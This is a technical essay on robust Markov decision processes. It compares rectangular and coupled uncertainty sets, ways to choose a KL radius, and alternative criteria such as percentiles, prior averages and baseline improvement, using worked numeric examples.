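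Where the noise enters also matters. Wang and colleagues put the walker's noise in its actions, because noise in the state could produce physically impossible positions. In one test they moved the mean of that noise, the kind of change a KL adversary makes. In others they changed the length of the walker's thigh or torso. A walker has fewer motors than state variables, so this noise can reach only some of the nearby states, and a longer thigh may lead to others. Such a change can lie outside a KL ball of any radius, so the KL guarantee doesn't explain why EWoK generally did better in the length tests too.

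### Faults that no single cause produces

Rectangularity lets the adversary choose the dynamics of each state separately, although in reality one cause may affect many states. Suppose a task has two steps, and both must succeed. An unknown setting x, between 0 and 0.2, gives the first step a failure probability of x and the second a failure probability of 0.2 − x. The success rate is

(1 − x)(0.8 + x) = 0.8 + 0.2x − x²

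Suppose a policy must complete two steps that fail with probabilities x and 0.2 − x, where x is between 0 and 0.2. It succeeds with probability (1 − x)(0.8 + x), which is 0.81 at x = 0.1 and falls to 0.80 at either end of the range, so the real worst case is 0.80. A rectangular set lets each step fail with probability 0.2, so the computed worst case is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The gap grows with the number of steps. If the failure probabilities of ten steps sum to 0.2, the real worst case is still 0.80, but the rectangular one is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

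This error makes the robust value too low, so it is still a valid lower bound, but it can lead to a poor decision. An alternative with a known success rate of 0.7 looks better than the computed 0.64 but is worse than the real worst case. Shrinking the sets to compensate risks losing the lower bound. If the analyst caps each step's failure probability at 0.1, the rectangular worst case is 0.81, which is above the real one.

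Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* that rectangular uncertainty sets are too conservative. They compare a ball, which limits the root of the summed squared errors over all state-action pairs, with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The ball's share of the rectangular set's volume shrinks exponentially with the number of states. Most of the rectangular set lies near its corners, where all the transition probabilities are badly wrong at once.

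The effect on the robust value is much smaller than this comparison suggests. Suppose the ball has radius β and errors at n state-action pairs all do equal harm. The adversary does the most harm by giving each pair an error of β/√n, whereas the rectangular set allows an error of β at every pair. For small errors, the rectangular set overstates the loss by a factor of √n. With 100 pairs, that is still a factor of 10.

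### Why not use the coupled set directly?

Evaluating a policy over a general coupled set is NP-hard, as the Hamiltonian cycle construction showed. Grand-Clément proves it remains NP-hard even when all states share one unknown distribution p over next states, provided rewards may depend on the next state.

The proof uses a graph whose nodes are the states. Moving between two nodes earns 0 if an edge joins them and 1 if not, and staying at a node earns 1. The adversary chooses p to minimize the average reward. It can do this by spreading the probability evenly over the largest group of nodes that are all joined to one another, which makes the average reward 1 divided by the size of that group. Computing the worst case would therefore give the size of this group, which is known to be hard to compute.

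Coupled uncertainty sets can be easier to compute with when they have more structure. The main structured types are factor models, limits on the number of deviations, and balls around the whole transition matrix.

#### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, build all the transition probabilities by mixing a few unknown distributions, called factors, with known weights. This is the linear structure used earlier for large problems, and the adversary again distorts each factor separately. Goyal and Grand-Clement describe their model as significantly less conservative than earlier approaches.

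Grand-Clément's 2026 notes qualify that claim. If rewards do not depend on the next state, a factor set gives every policy the same worst-case value as the sa-rectangular set in which each state-action pair chooses its factors independently. The harm done by a factor depends only on the average next-state value under it, so the worst choice of each factor is the same for every pair that uses it. An adversary who could choose separately for each pair therefore could not lower the value further.

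In the two-step task, by contrast, the first step is worst at x = 0.2 and the second at x = 0. A model with independently chosen factors cannot represent this conflict, so it cannot recover the 0.80. Goyal and Grand-Clement still reported better worst-case rewards with such a model than with an s-rectangular set in their experiments. The later result implies that this gain must come from a difference in what the two sets allow at individual states, not from the coupling.

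#### Limits on the number of deviations

In another model, which Grand-Clément calls Lightning Does Not Strike Twice, the adversary may depart from the nominal dynamics at most k times along a trajectory. A Bellman equation works if the state includes the number of deviations left. With j left, the adversary chooses at each step whether to keep the nominal dynamics and all j deviations, or to use the worst distribution now and continue with j − 1.

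For the machine with a KL radius of 0.1, each deviation raises the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.257 for one step:

| Deviations allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value | 5.26 | 4.52 | 4.02 | 3.32 | 3.06 | 3.02 |

Grand-Clément objects that the decision maker in this model must know how many deviations have occurred, which she usually cannot tell from the states alone. This matters more for finding the best policy than for evaluating a fixed policy that ignores the count, because in evaluation only the adversary needs to track it.

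A generalisation called k-rectangularity covers other ways past choices can restrict later ones. It multiplies the number of states by up to k, which may be very large, and applies only to problems with a fixed number of steps.

#### A ball around the whole transition matrix

Kumar and colleagues study sets that are L_p balls, where a single limit β bounds the L_p norm of the error over all state-action pairs. (For p = 2, this norm is the root of the sum of squares.) They point out that the standard hardness proof does not apply to a ball, because it requires sets with many separate linear constraints. The proof therefore leaves open whether evaluation over a ball is easy, and they call the problem "potentially tractable".

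Their method starts by dividing β among the state-action pairs. Each division b gives an ordinary sa-rectangular set, and together these sets make up the whole ball. For each division, the worst kernel has the form P0 − b kᵀ. Here b says how much to change each pair, and k is a direction of change common to all pairs, which moves probability from high-valued next states to low-valued ones. A standard formula for inverting a matrix after such a change then gives

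robust value = nominal value − max over b and k of { γ (k·V)(d·b) / (1 + γ k·U) }

where V holds the nominal state values, d·b is the discounted sum of b that the policy meets under the nominal dynamics, and U is the value function with b in place of the reward. The formula uses only nominal quantities, and a binary search finds the size of the penalty.

Each step of the search has to find the best division b, which is difficult. For p = 2, Kumar and colleagues use an approximate eigenvector method that takes time of order S³A³. If it misses the best b, the computed penalty is too small and the robust value too high, so the result is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. In their tests, the eigenvector method found much larger penalties than random sampling did in the same time. A general-purpose optimiser did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution.

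The method also requires the full transition matrix and a radius small enough that no kernel in the ball has a negative probability. If any transition has zero nominal probability, no positive radius is small enough, because the ball will include kernels that push that probability below zero. This rules out the machine example, where a broken machine has zero probability of running again. Kumar and colleagues leave KL balls to future work.

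#### Bracketing the real worst case

When one or two known parameters cause all the uncertainty, a simpler approach is to simulate the policy at many parameter values and take the lowest return. This can miss the worst parameter value, so it gives an upper estimate of the real worst case, apart from sampling noise. A rectangular set that contains all the resulting dynamics gives a lower bound. In the two-step task, trying x = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.80, and the rectangular set gives 0.64. Simulating every combination becomes impractical with many parameters, since ten values for each of ten parameters make ten billion combinations.

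### How large should the radius be?

The robust value is a guaranteed lower bound only if the real dynamics lie in the uncertainty set. The guarantee fails if the radius is too small to include them, but a radius that is too large may make the bound too low to be useful. The right radius depends on why the nominal dynamics might be wrong.

If the only problem is limited data, the radius can be calculated statistically. In large samples, 2N times the KL divergence between the true distribution and the observed frequencies approximately follows a chi-square distribution, whose degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of possible next states. The machine has two possible next states, so its 95% radius is 3.84/(2N). The table assumes that 10% of the observed running steps ended in breakdown.

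| Running steps observed | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% KL radius | 0.019 | 0.0019 | 0.00019 |
| Highest failure probability in the ball | 0.164 | 0.119 | 0.106 |
| Robust value | 4.04 | 4.83 | 5.12 |

This approximation needs every possible outcome to appear in the sample several times. A KL ball around the observed frequencies excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome that never appeared. If breakdowns can happen but the sample contains none, the true dynamics lie outside the ball at any radius.

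If the owner moves the machine to a dustier workshop, where it fails with probability 0.2, its real value is 3.57, below all three robust values in the table. Collecting more data in the old workshop makes the estimates worse, because the ball shrinks around dynamics that no longer apply. The divergence between the workshops is 0.044, which the owner could not have learned from the old data.

A radius for a change of environment therefore has to come from other information:

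- **Physical or contractual limits.** If the manufacturer guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.2 in any workshop, the radius should be 0.044.
- **Earlier changes of environment.** Suppose the owner knows how far the dynamics at 19 other workshops diverged from the nominal ones. If the new workshop is as typical as those, there is only a 1 in 20 chance that its divergence is the largest of all 20. A radius equal to the largest of the 19 therefore covers the new workshop with probability of at least 95%.
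- **A small sample from the new environment.** It may be too small to estimate the new dynamics well but large enough to show that a proposed radius is too small.

The radius can vary between transitions. In a card game, for example, the rules and the deck are known exactly, so transitions that depend only on them can have a radius of zero, while those that depend on an opponent's moves need a larger one.

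### Reporting a curve instead of a single value

Often none of this information is available. The analyst can then compute the robust value at many radii and report the whole curve. For the machine with KL balls, it looks like this:

| KL radius δ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.31 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 0.100 | 0.145 | 0.207 | 0.257 | 0.332 | 0.495 | 0.689 | 1 |
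| Robust value | 5.26 | 4.34 | 3.50 | 3.02 | 2.50 | 1.83 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

The worst-case value falls fastest when the radius is near zero, so evenly spaced radii would miss much of the drop. Increasing the radius from 0 to 0.01 lowers the value by 0.92, while increasing it from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by only 0.44.

If there is a minimum acceptable value, the analyst can also report the radius at which the policy's robust value falls below it. A binary search finds this radius because the robust value never rises as δ grows. Leasing the machine out was worth 4.5 for certain, and the robust value of running it drops to 4.5 at a radius of 0.0065, where the worst-case failure probability is 13.6%. To use this result, the owner only has to judge whether the failure probability could plausibly exceed 13.6%, and a mechanic might be able to tell her.

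In larger models, the worst kernel at the critical radius serves the same purpose by showing which transitions would have to change and by how much. If those changes are implausible, for instance because they combine faults with different causes, the policy may be acceptable at a larger radius. Two policies can be compared by their critical radii only if both radii are computed with the same divergence, nominal dynamics and time step.

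A flat curve may mean that the policy copes well with changes in the dynamics, or only that the nominal model has too little randomness for the adversary to exploit, as in the prostate cancer simulator. The analyst can check for the second case by looking at how much the values of the sampled next states vary at each state-action pair. If they hardly vary anywhere, the curve would be flat for almost any policy.

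## What does the worst-case value leave unsaid about expected performance?

The expected performance of a policy can mean its value under the nominal dynamics or its average value over the environments where it is deployed. The two are equal if the policy runs only in the nominal environment, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

Estimating the nominal value takes almost no extra work, because it uses the same samples as the robust value. With simulated trajectories, the estimate is the average return. The machine's return has a standard deviation of 2.73, so 1,000 trajectories estimate its nominal value of 5.26 with a standard error of 0.09. With stored next states, the analyst replaces the worst-case mean in each Bellman update with the ordinary mean.

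Calculating a policy's average performance in deployment requires the probability of meeting each environment, which samples of the nominal dynamics don't contain. The uncertainty set doesn't supply it either, because it specifies which dynamics the analyst considers possible but not how likely they are. For example, a ball of radius 0.1 is equally consistent with nearly every environment matching the nominal one and with every environment lying at the edge of the ball.

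### The robust ranking can reverse the ranking by averages

Suppose policy A returns 10 with nominal probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, as in the earlier example, and policy B always returns 7.5. With a KL radius of 0.1, A's worst-case mean is 7.43, so B ranks higher on robust value. But A's nominal value is much higher, at 9 compared with 7.5 for B.

A also has the higher deployment average unless its average failure probability exceeds 0.25. No environment in the ball has a failure probability above 0.257, so B can have the higher average only if almost every deployment environment is close to the worst one. If each environment were either nominal or the worst in the ball, the worst would have to occur about 96% of the time.

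Two policies can also have the same robust value but very different nominal values. A policy whose return is always 7.43 has the same robust value as A, but its nominal value is 1.57 lower.

In a problem with many steps, even the average transition probabilities do not determine the average value in deployment. Suppose half of all workshops break the machine with probability 0.05 per step and the other half with probability 0.15. The average probability is still 0.1, but the machine is worth 6.90 in the first kind of workshop and 4.26 in the second, which averages to 5.58, above the nominal value of 5.26. With failure probabilities of 0 and 0.2, the average value would be 6.79. The average exceeds the nominal value because the value, 1/(0.1 + 0.9q), is a convex function of the failure probability q, so decreasing q by a given amount raises the value more than increasing q by the same amount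 lowers it.

This gain arises because each machine stays in one workshop. If the failure probability were redrawn at every step, the machine would behave as if that probability were always 0.1, and its value would be 5.26. The average value in deployment therefore depends on how long each environment lasts as well as how common it is.

### Bounds from both sides

If every environment in deployment lies in the uncertainty set, a policy's average return is at least its robust value. The guarantee is weaker if some environments lie outside the set. For example, if one in twenty does and returns are never negative, the average for A, whose robust value is 7.43, could be as low as 0.95 × 7.43 = 7.06.

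The same dual gives an upper bound. The highest mean of V over the ball is minus the lowest mean of −V, so we can put −V into the KL formula and reverse the sign of the result:

highest mean = inf over λ > 0 of { λ log E0[exp(V/λ)] + λδ }

Nilim and El Ghaoui solve this version in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* because they minimise costs, which makes their worst case the highest expected cost.

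For A with δ = 0.1, the best λ is about 2.1 and the highest mean is 9.99. The favourable adversary reaches this mean by cutting the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.0009. Any other λ gives a larger but still valid upper bound. For the machine, using the highest mean in every Bellman update gives 9.92, so its value in any environment in the ball lies between 3.02 and 9.92.

On average, the plug-in estimate is too high for the lowest mean and too low for the highest, so a small sample makes the range look narrower than it is. With two samples, the expected estimates for A are 8.60 and 9.40, while the exact bounds are 7.43 and 9.99.

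The two bounds don't determine where in the range the average lies. The machine's average of 5.58 is much nearer the lower bound, but a different mix of workshops could move it anywhere between the two. If one policy's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the first policy has the higher value in every environment in the set, and therefore the higher average under any mix of them. The bounds can't rank A and B this way, because B's 7.5 lies inside A's range.

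### What it costs to optimise the worst case alone

An owner who chooses B gains 0.07 in the worst case but loses 1.5 under the nominal dynamics. On one task in the EWoK experiments, the robust walker also performed worse in the nominal simulator than the ordinary walkers.

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, measured how much performance is given up for robustness across a range of policies. Their objections to the pure worst-case approach include that it treats the nominal parameters as just another member of the uncertainty set, although they may be close to the true ones, and that it can produce a policy that is mediocre under all parameters.

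In one example, a machine gets more expensive to run as it wears out. At each stage, the owner either replaces it at a known cost or keeps running it at a cost known only to within an interval. The policy with the lowest nominal cost has an expected cost of 16.79 under the nominal figures and 29.28 in the worst case. The policy with the lowest worst-case cost has expected costs of 18.76 and 25.68, respectively. Full robustness thus raises the nominal cost by 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by 12%. Among the policies in between, a lower worst-case cost comes with a higher nominal cost.

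Xu and Mannor also simulated the policies with running costs drawn at random from the intervals. Policies close to the nominal optimum had the lowest average cost, while those that gave more weight to the worst case did better under a heavy penalty for large deviations. The setup gave the near-nominal policies an advantage on average cost, because the nominal running costs were the means of the random ones.

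The loss in nominal return from using a robust policy also depends on the uncertainty set. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's experiments, the robust policy for a factor set had a better nominal return than the one for an s-rectangular set.

Robust policies can also perform better on average in deployment. In the prostate cancer study by Xie and colleagues, the policies trained against an adversary did better even when the settings were random, with no adversary. A policy tuned to one nominal model may do badly under most other models, in which case protection against bad settings also helps in ordinary ones.

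### Ties between robust policies

Several policies can also tie for the best robust value. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, only the second of which gives a reward. In the first state, one action moves to the second state with an unknown probability x between 0 and 0.5, and the other action moves there with probability 2x. In the worst case x is 0, neither action ever leaves the first state, and every policy has a robust value of 0. For any other x, the second action is better. With a discount factor of 0.9 and x = 0.25, always choosing the second action gives a value of 4.50, compared with 2.90 for always choosing the first action.

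KL balls produce such ties when the radius is large. Suppose the owner can buy a second machine that breaks with nominal probability 0.01. With a radius of 5, the adversary can make either machine fail after its first step, so both have a robust value of 1, even though the nominal value is 9.17 for the second machine and 5.26 for the first.

An algorithm that returns any policy with the best robust value might choose the worse machine. Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, describe this problem for robust optimisation in general and propose accepting a robust solution only if no other solution does at least as well under every parameter in the uncertainty set and strictly better under at least one. In tests on portfolios, inventories and project schedules, such solutions offered considerable potential gains and took little extra computation to find.

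Abate and colleagues apply the same requirement to robust MDPs, using concepts from game theory. They prove that at least one policy with the best robust value always meets it, and their algorithm finds such a policy with a small overhead compared with ordinary robust value iteration. Their motivation is that many environments are not adversarial. The wind around a drone, for instance, does not depend on the drone's controller.

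Even without this refinement, no policy can beat a robust optimum under every model in a compact set, because its worst-case return would then be higher too. The refinement also rules out choosing a policy when another is never worse and sometimes better. It does not help with near-ties such as this one, where B's robust value exceeds A's by 0.07, so tie-breaking never selects A, however much A would gain under other models.

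### Alternatives that use more information

#### Reporting or weighting the two values

The simplest remedy is to report the nominal and robust values side by side. For a fixed policy this needs no new assumption, and it would show that A's worst-case value is 0.07 lower but its nominal value is 1.5 higher. Someone still has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, and the two values give only a lower bound on the average performance in deployment.

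One can choose a policy automatically by maximising a weighted sum of its nominal value, with weight w, and its robust value, with weight 1 − w. When only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor's linear programming method finds the best policies for all weights in one pass, so the decision maker can see the whole trade-off curve before choosing w.

Xu and Mannor use a small example to show an awkward property of the weighted sum when transitions are uncertain. A process moves to a left or a right branch with equal probability. The right branch always leads to a state with a safe action, whose reward is 5, and a risky action, whose reward is 8 nominally and 4 in the worst case. The left branch nominally gives a reward of 10 without reaching that state, but in the worst case it leads there too. The nominal and worst-case values have equal weight.

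- After the right branch, the safe action scores 5 + 5 = 10 and the risky one 8 + 4 = 12, so the risky action is better.
- After the left branch, the nominal reward is 10 whatever the policy does in that state. Only the worst case matters, and there 5 beats 4, so the safe action is better.

The best action in a state therefore depends on how the process got there. Solving a Bellman equation on the original states cannot find the best policy, and the problem may be intractable. Evaluating a fixed policy avoids this difficulty because each of the two values has its own Bellman equation.

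Mixing the nominal and worst-case dynamics at each step restores the Bellman equation. The adversary then controls each transition with probability 1 − w, which is equivalent to using a smaller rectangular set around P0. The resulting value differs from the weighted sum of the nominal and robust values. With w = 0.5 and a KL radius of 0.1, the machine's failure probability becomes 0.178 and its value 3.84, while the weighted sum is 4.14.

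Deep reinforcement learning also uses weighting. According to Andam and colleagues, one family of methods for resisting disturbed observations adds a robustness term with a fixed weight to the ordinary training loss.

#### Percentiles

An analyst who has a probability distribution over the dynamics can report a percentile of the policy's value, which is the value that the policy reaches with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Delage and Mannor (2010) use this criterion in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* because a strategy's actual performance often differs greatly from what its designer expected, since the model's parameters are estimates. Their earlier conference paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, presents this criterion as a trade-off between optimistic and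 pessimistic views of the uncertainty.

For a fixed policy, the calculation only requires drawing many sets of dynamics from the distribution, solving the ordinary Bellman equation for each, and sorting the values. If the owner has seen 10 breakdowns in 100 running steps and considered all failure probabilities equally likely beforehand, the machine's value averages about 5.2 over the remaining uncertainty and is at least about 4.1 with probability 95%.

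Finding the policy with the best percentile is NP-hard, so *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) uses robust MDPs to approximate it. According to the paper, the criterion is appealing because a high-confidence guarantee makes stakeholders less likely to be disappointed after deployment, and lets them gather more data or choose another strategy if the guarantee is too low.

A robust value can stand in for a percentile if the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics with probability 95%. For the machine, the robust value at the 95% KL radius was 4.04, which is close to the percentile. With more next states, the robust value is much lower than the percentile. For a single state-action pair with 11 possible next states and N samples, the 95% radius is δ = 18.3/(2N). When δ is small, the worst mean lies √(2δ) standard deviations below the nominal one, or 4.3 standard errors,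 whereas the 5th percentile of the mean is only 1.6 standard errors below. The gap arises because a set that holds all the probabilities at once allows for errors in every direction, although only one direction lowers the value.

The percentile doesn't reflect how bad the remaining 5% of cases are. A 4% chance that the machine always breaks after one step hardly changes the 95% guarantee. The criterion also needs a distribution over the dynamics, and we cannot get one for the new workshop from the old workshop's data.

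#### Averages over a prior

Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, give the example of somebody who wants to earn as much as possible and can either found a startup or teach in a school. The startup might make a fortune or go bankrupt, so a person who considers only the worst case will always choose teaching. The paper's soft-robust objective replaces the minimum return over the uncertainty set with an average, weighted by a probability distribution that the user supplies. A distribution concentrated on bad models gives a cautious policy, and one concentrated on a single target model gives an aggressive one.

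This is the average return in deployment if the user's distribution is right, so the answer is only as good as that distribution. A less obvious limitation is that the algorithm updates its value estimates with the average transition probabilities. Derman and colleagues claim that the average return over models equals the return under the average model, which is correct if the environment is redrawn at every step but not if one environment persists.

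A policy's average performance over several possible dynamics can differ from its performance under the average dynamics. Suppose a broken machine returns to work with probability 0.1 per step, and its failure probability per step is either 0.05 or 0.15, with equal chance. In the long run, the machine works 66.7% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, which averages to 53.3%. With the average failure probability of 0.1, it works 50% of the time. If the prior averages to the nominal dynamics, an algorithm based on the average model optimises the nominal return.

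*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Xu and Mannor, describes a method that requires less than a full prior. The user specifies nested uncertainty sets and a confidence level for each, and the method finds the worst case over all distributions consistent with them. Suppose the owner is sure that the true dynamics lie within a KL radius of 0.1 and thinks there is at least a 50% chance that they lie within 0.01. The least favourable distribution puts half the probability on the worst kernel in each ball, where the machine's values are 4.34 for the smaller ball and 3.02 for the larger. Its average value is therefore at least (4.34 + 3.02)/2 = 3.68.

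A little information of this kind can change a decision. A's worst-case mean is 8.55 at a radius of 0.01 and 7.43 at a radius of 0.1. If the chance of being in the smaller ball is at least about 6%, A's average is guaranteed to exceed B's 7.5.

#### Improvement over a baseline

Users often need to decide whether to replace a policy that is already in use, called the baseline. One test accepts the new policy if its lowest value over the uncertainty set is at least the baseline's highest value. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out that even the baseline may fail this test when compared with itself, because its lowest and highest values are computed under different dynamics.

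Their method instead compares both policies under the same dynamics and maximizes the smallest improvement over the baseline across the whole set. Suppose the owner considers a price rise that brings in 1.1 per running step instead of 1 and doesn't affect breakdowns. The new policy's robust value is 3.32, far below the old policy's upper bound of 9.92, so the first test rejects it. But the new policy is worth 10% more in every environment, and the smallest improvement is 0.30.

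The method needs a baseline policy and a limit on the error in each transition distribution. If the limits hold, the chosen policy is never worse than the baseline under the true dynamics. The best policy may choose actions at random. In one example, the first of two actions gains 1 over the baseline under one set of dynamics and nothing under the other, while the second action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing each half the time guarantees an average gain of 0.5.

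Computing a policy's smallest improvement over the baseline is NP-hard, even when the policy is fixed and the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. The adversary must choose one kernel for both policies, so the problem no longer separates by state, as the robust Bellman equation requires. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm treats the baseline's own transitions as known exactly, which makes the baseline's return a constant and leaves an ordinary robust MDP. They consider this assumption reasonable because the data usually come from running the baseline.

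The criterion's result depends heavily on which policy is already in use. The owner keeps B if she is already using it, because switching to A could lose 0.07, but she would also keep A if she were using that, because switching to B could lose 2.49.

#### How the criteria rank A and B

All rows use a KL radius of 0.1 where the criterion needs one.

| Criterion | Extra input | When A ranks above B |
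|---|---|---|
| Nominal value | none | always (9 against 7.5) |
| Robust value | radius | never (7.43 against 7.5) |
| Weighted sum | radius and a weight | weight on the nominal value above about 4% |
| 95% percentile | distribution over environments | failure probability below 0.25 with probability 95% or more |
| Average over a prior | distribution over environments | average failure probability below 0.25 |
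| Nested sets | radii with confidence levels | at least about a 6% chance of a radius within 0.01 |
| Improvement over a baseline | radius and a baseline policy | only if A is the baseline |

### When no distribution can be justified

Defenders of the worst-case approach reply that the probabilities these alternatives require are often unavailable. Nilim and El Ghaoui object that a Bayesian treatment is hard to apply in practice because it requires perfect knowledge of the whole prior distribution over the transition matrix. In economics, Zhang and Zhou (2025) similarly argue that some sources of uncertainty, called Knightian uncertainty, are impossible to quantify or too complex to form beliefs about. They see this as a reason to design policies that perform well however the uncertainty resolves.

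When an analyst cannot rule out any distribution over the uncertainty set, the robust value is the highest lower bound they can guarantee for the deployment average, because one possible distribution puts all its probability on the worst kernel. Grand-Clément equivalently writes the worst case as the lowest of all weighted averages over the set.

Ignoring the worst case can also produce a policy that performs very badly when the nominal model is wrong. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) constructs a problem with only two possible models. The policy that is best for the nominal model has a worst-case value below the best robust policy's by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ), the same order as the highest possible value. In that sense it is no better than an arbitrary policy. The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not how common they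 are.

The reply is strongest when the analyst knows nothing about the relative likelihood of environments, which is rare. Choosing a radius already requires judging which dynamics are plausible, and Xu and Mannor complain that analysts often make this judgement by an ad hoc criterion. An analyst who can defend a radius of 0.1 can probably also say whether there is at least a 6% chance that the true dynamics are within 0.01, which is enough to prefer A. The lack of a prior also doesn't justify leaving out the nominal value, because estimating it requires no prior.
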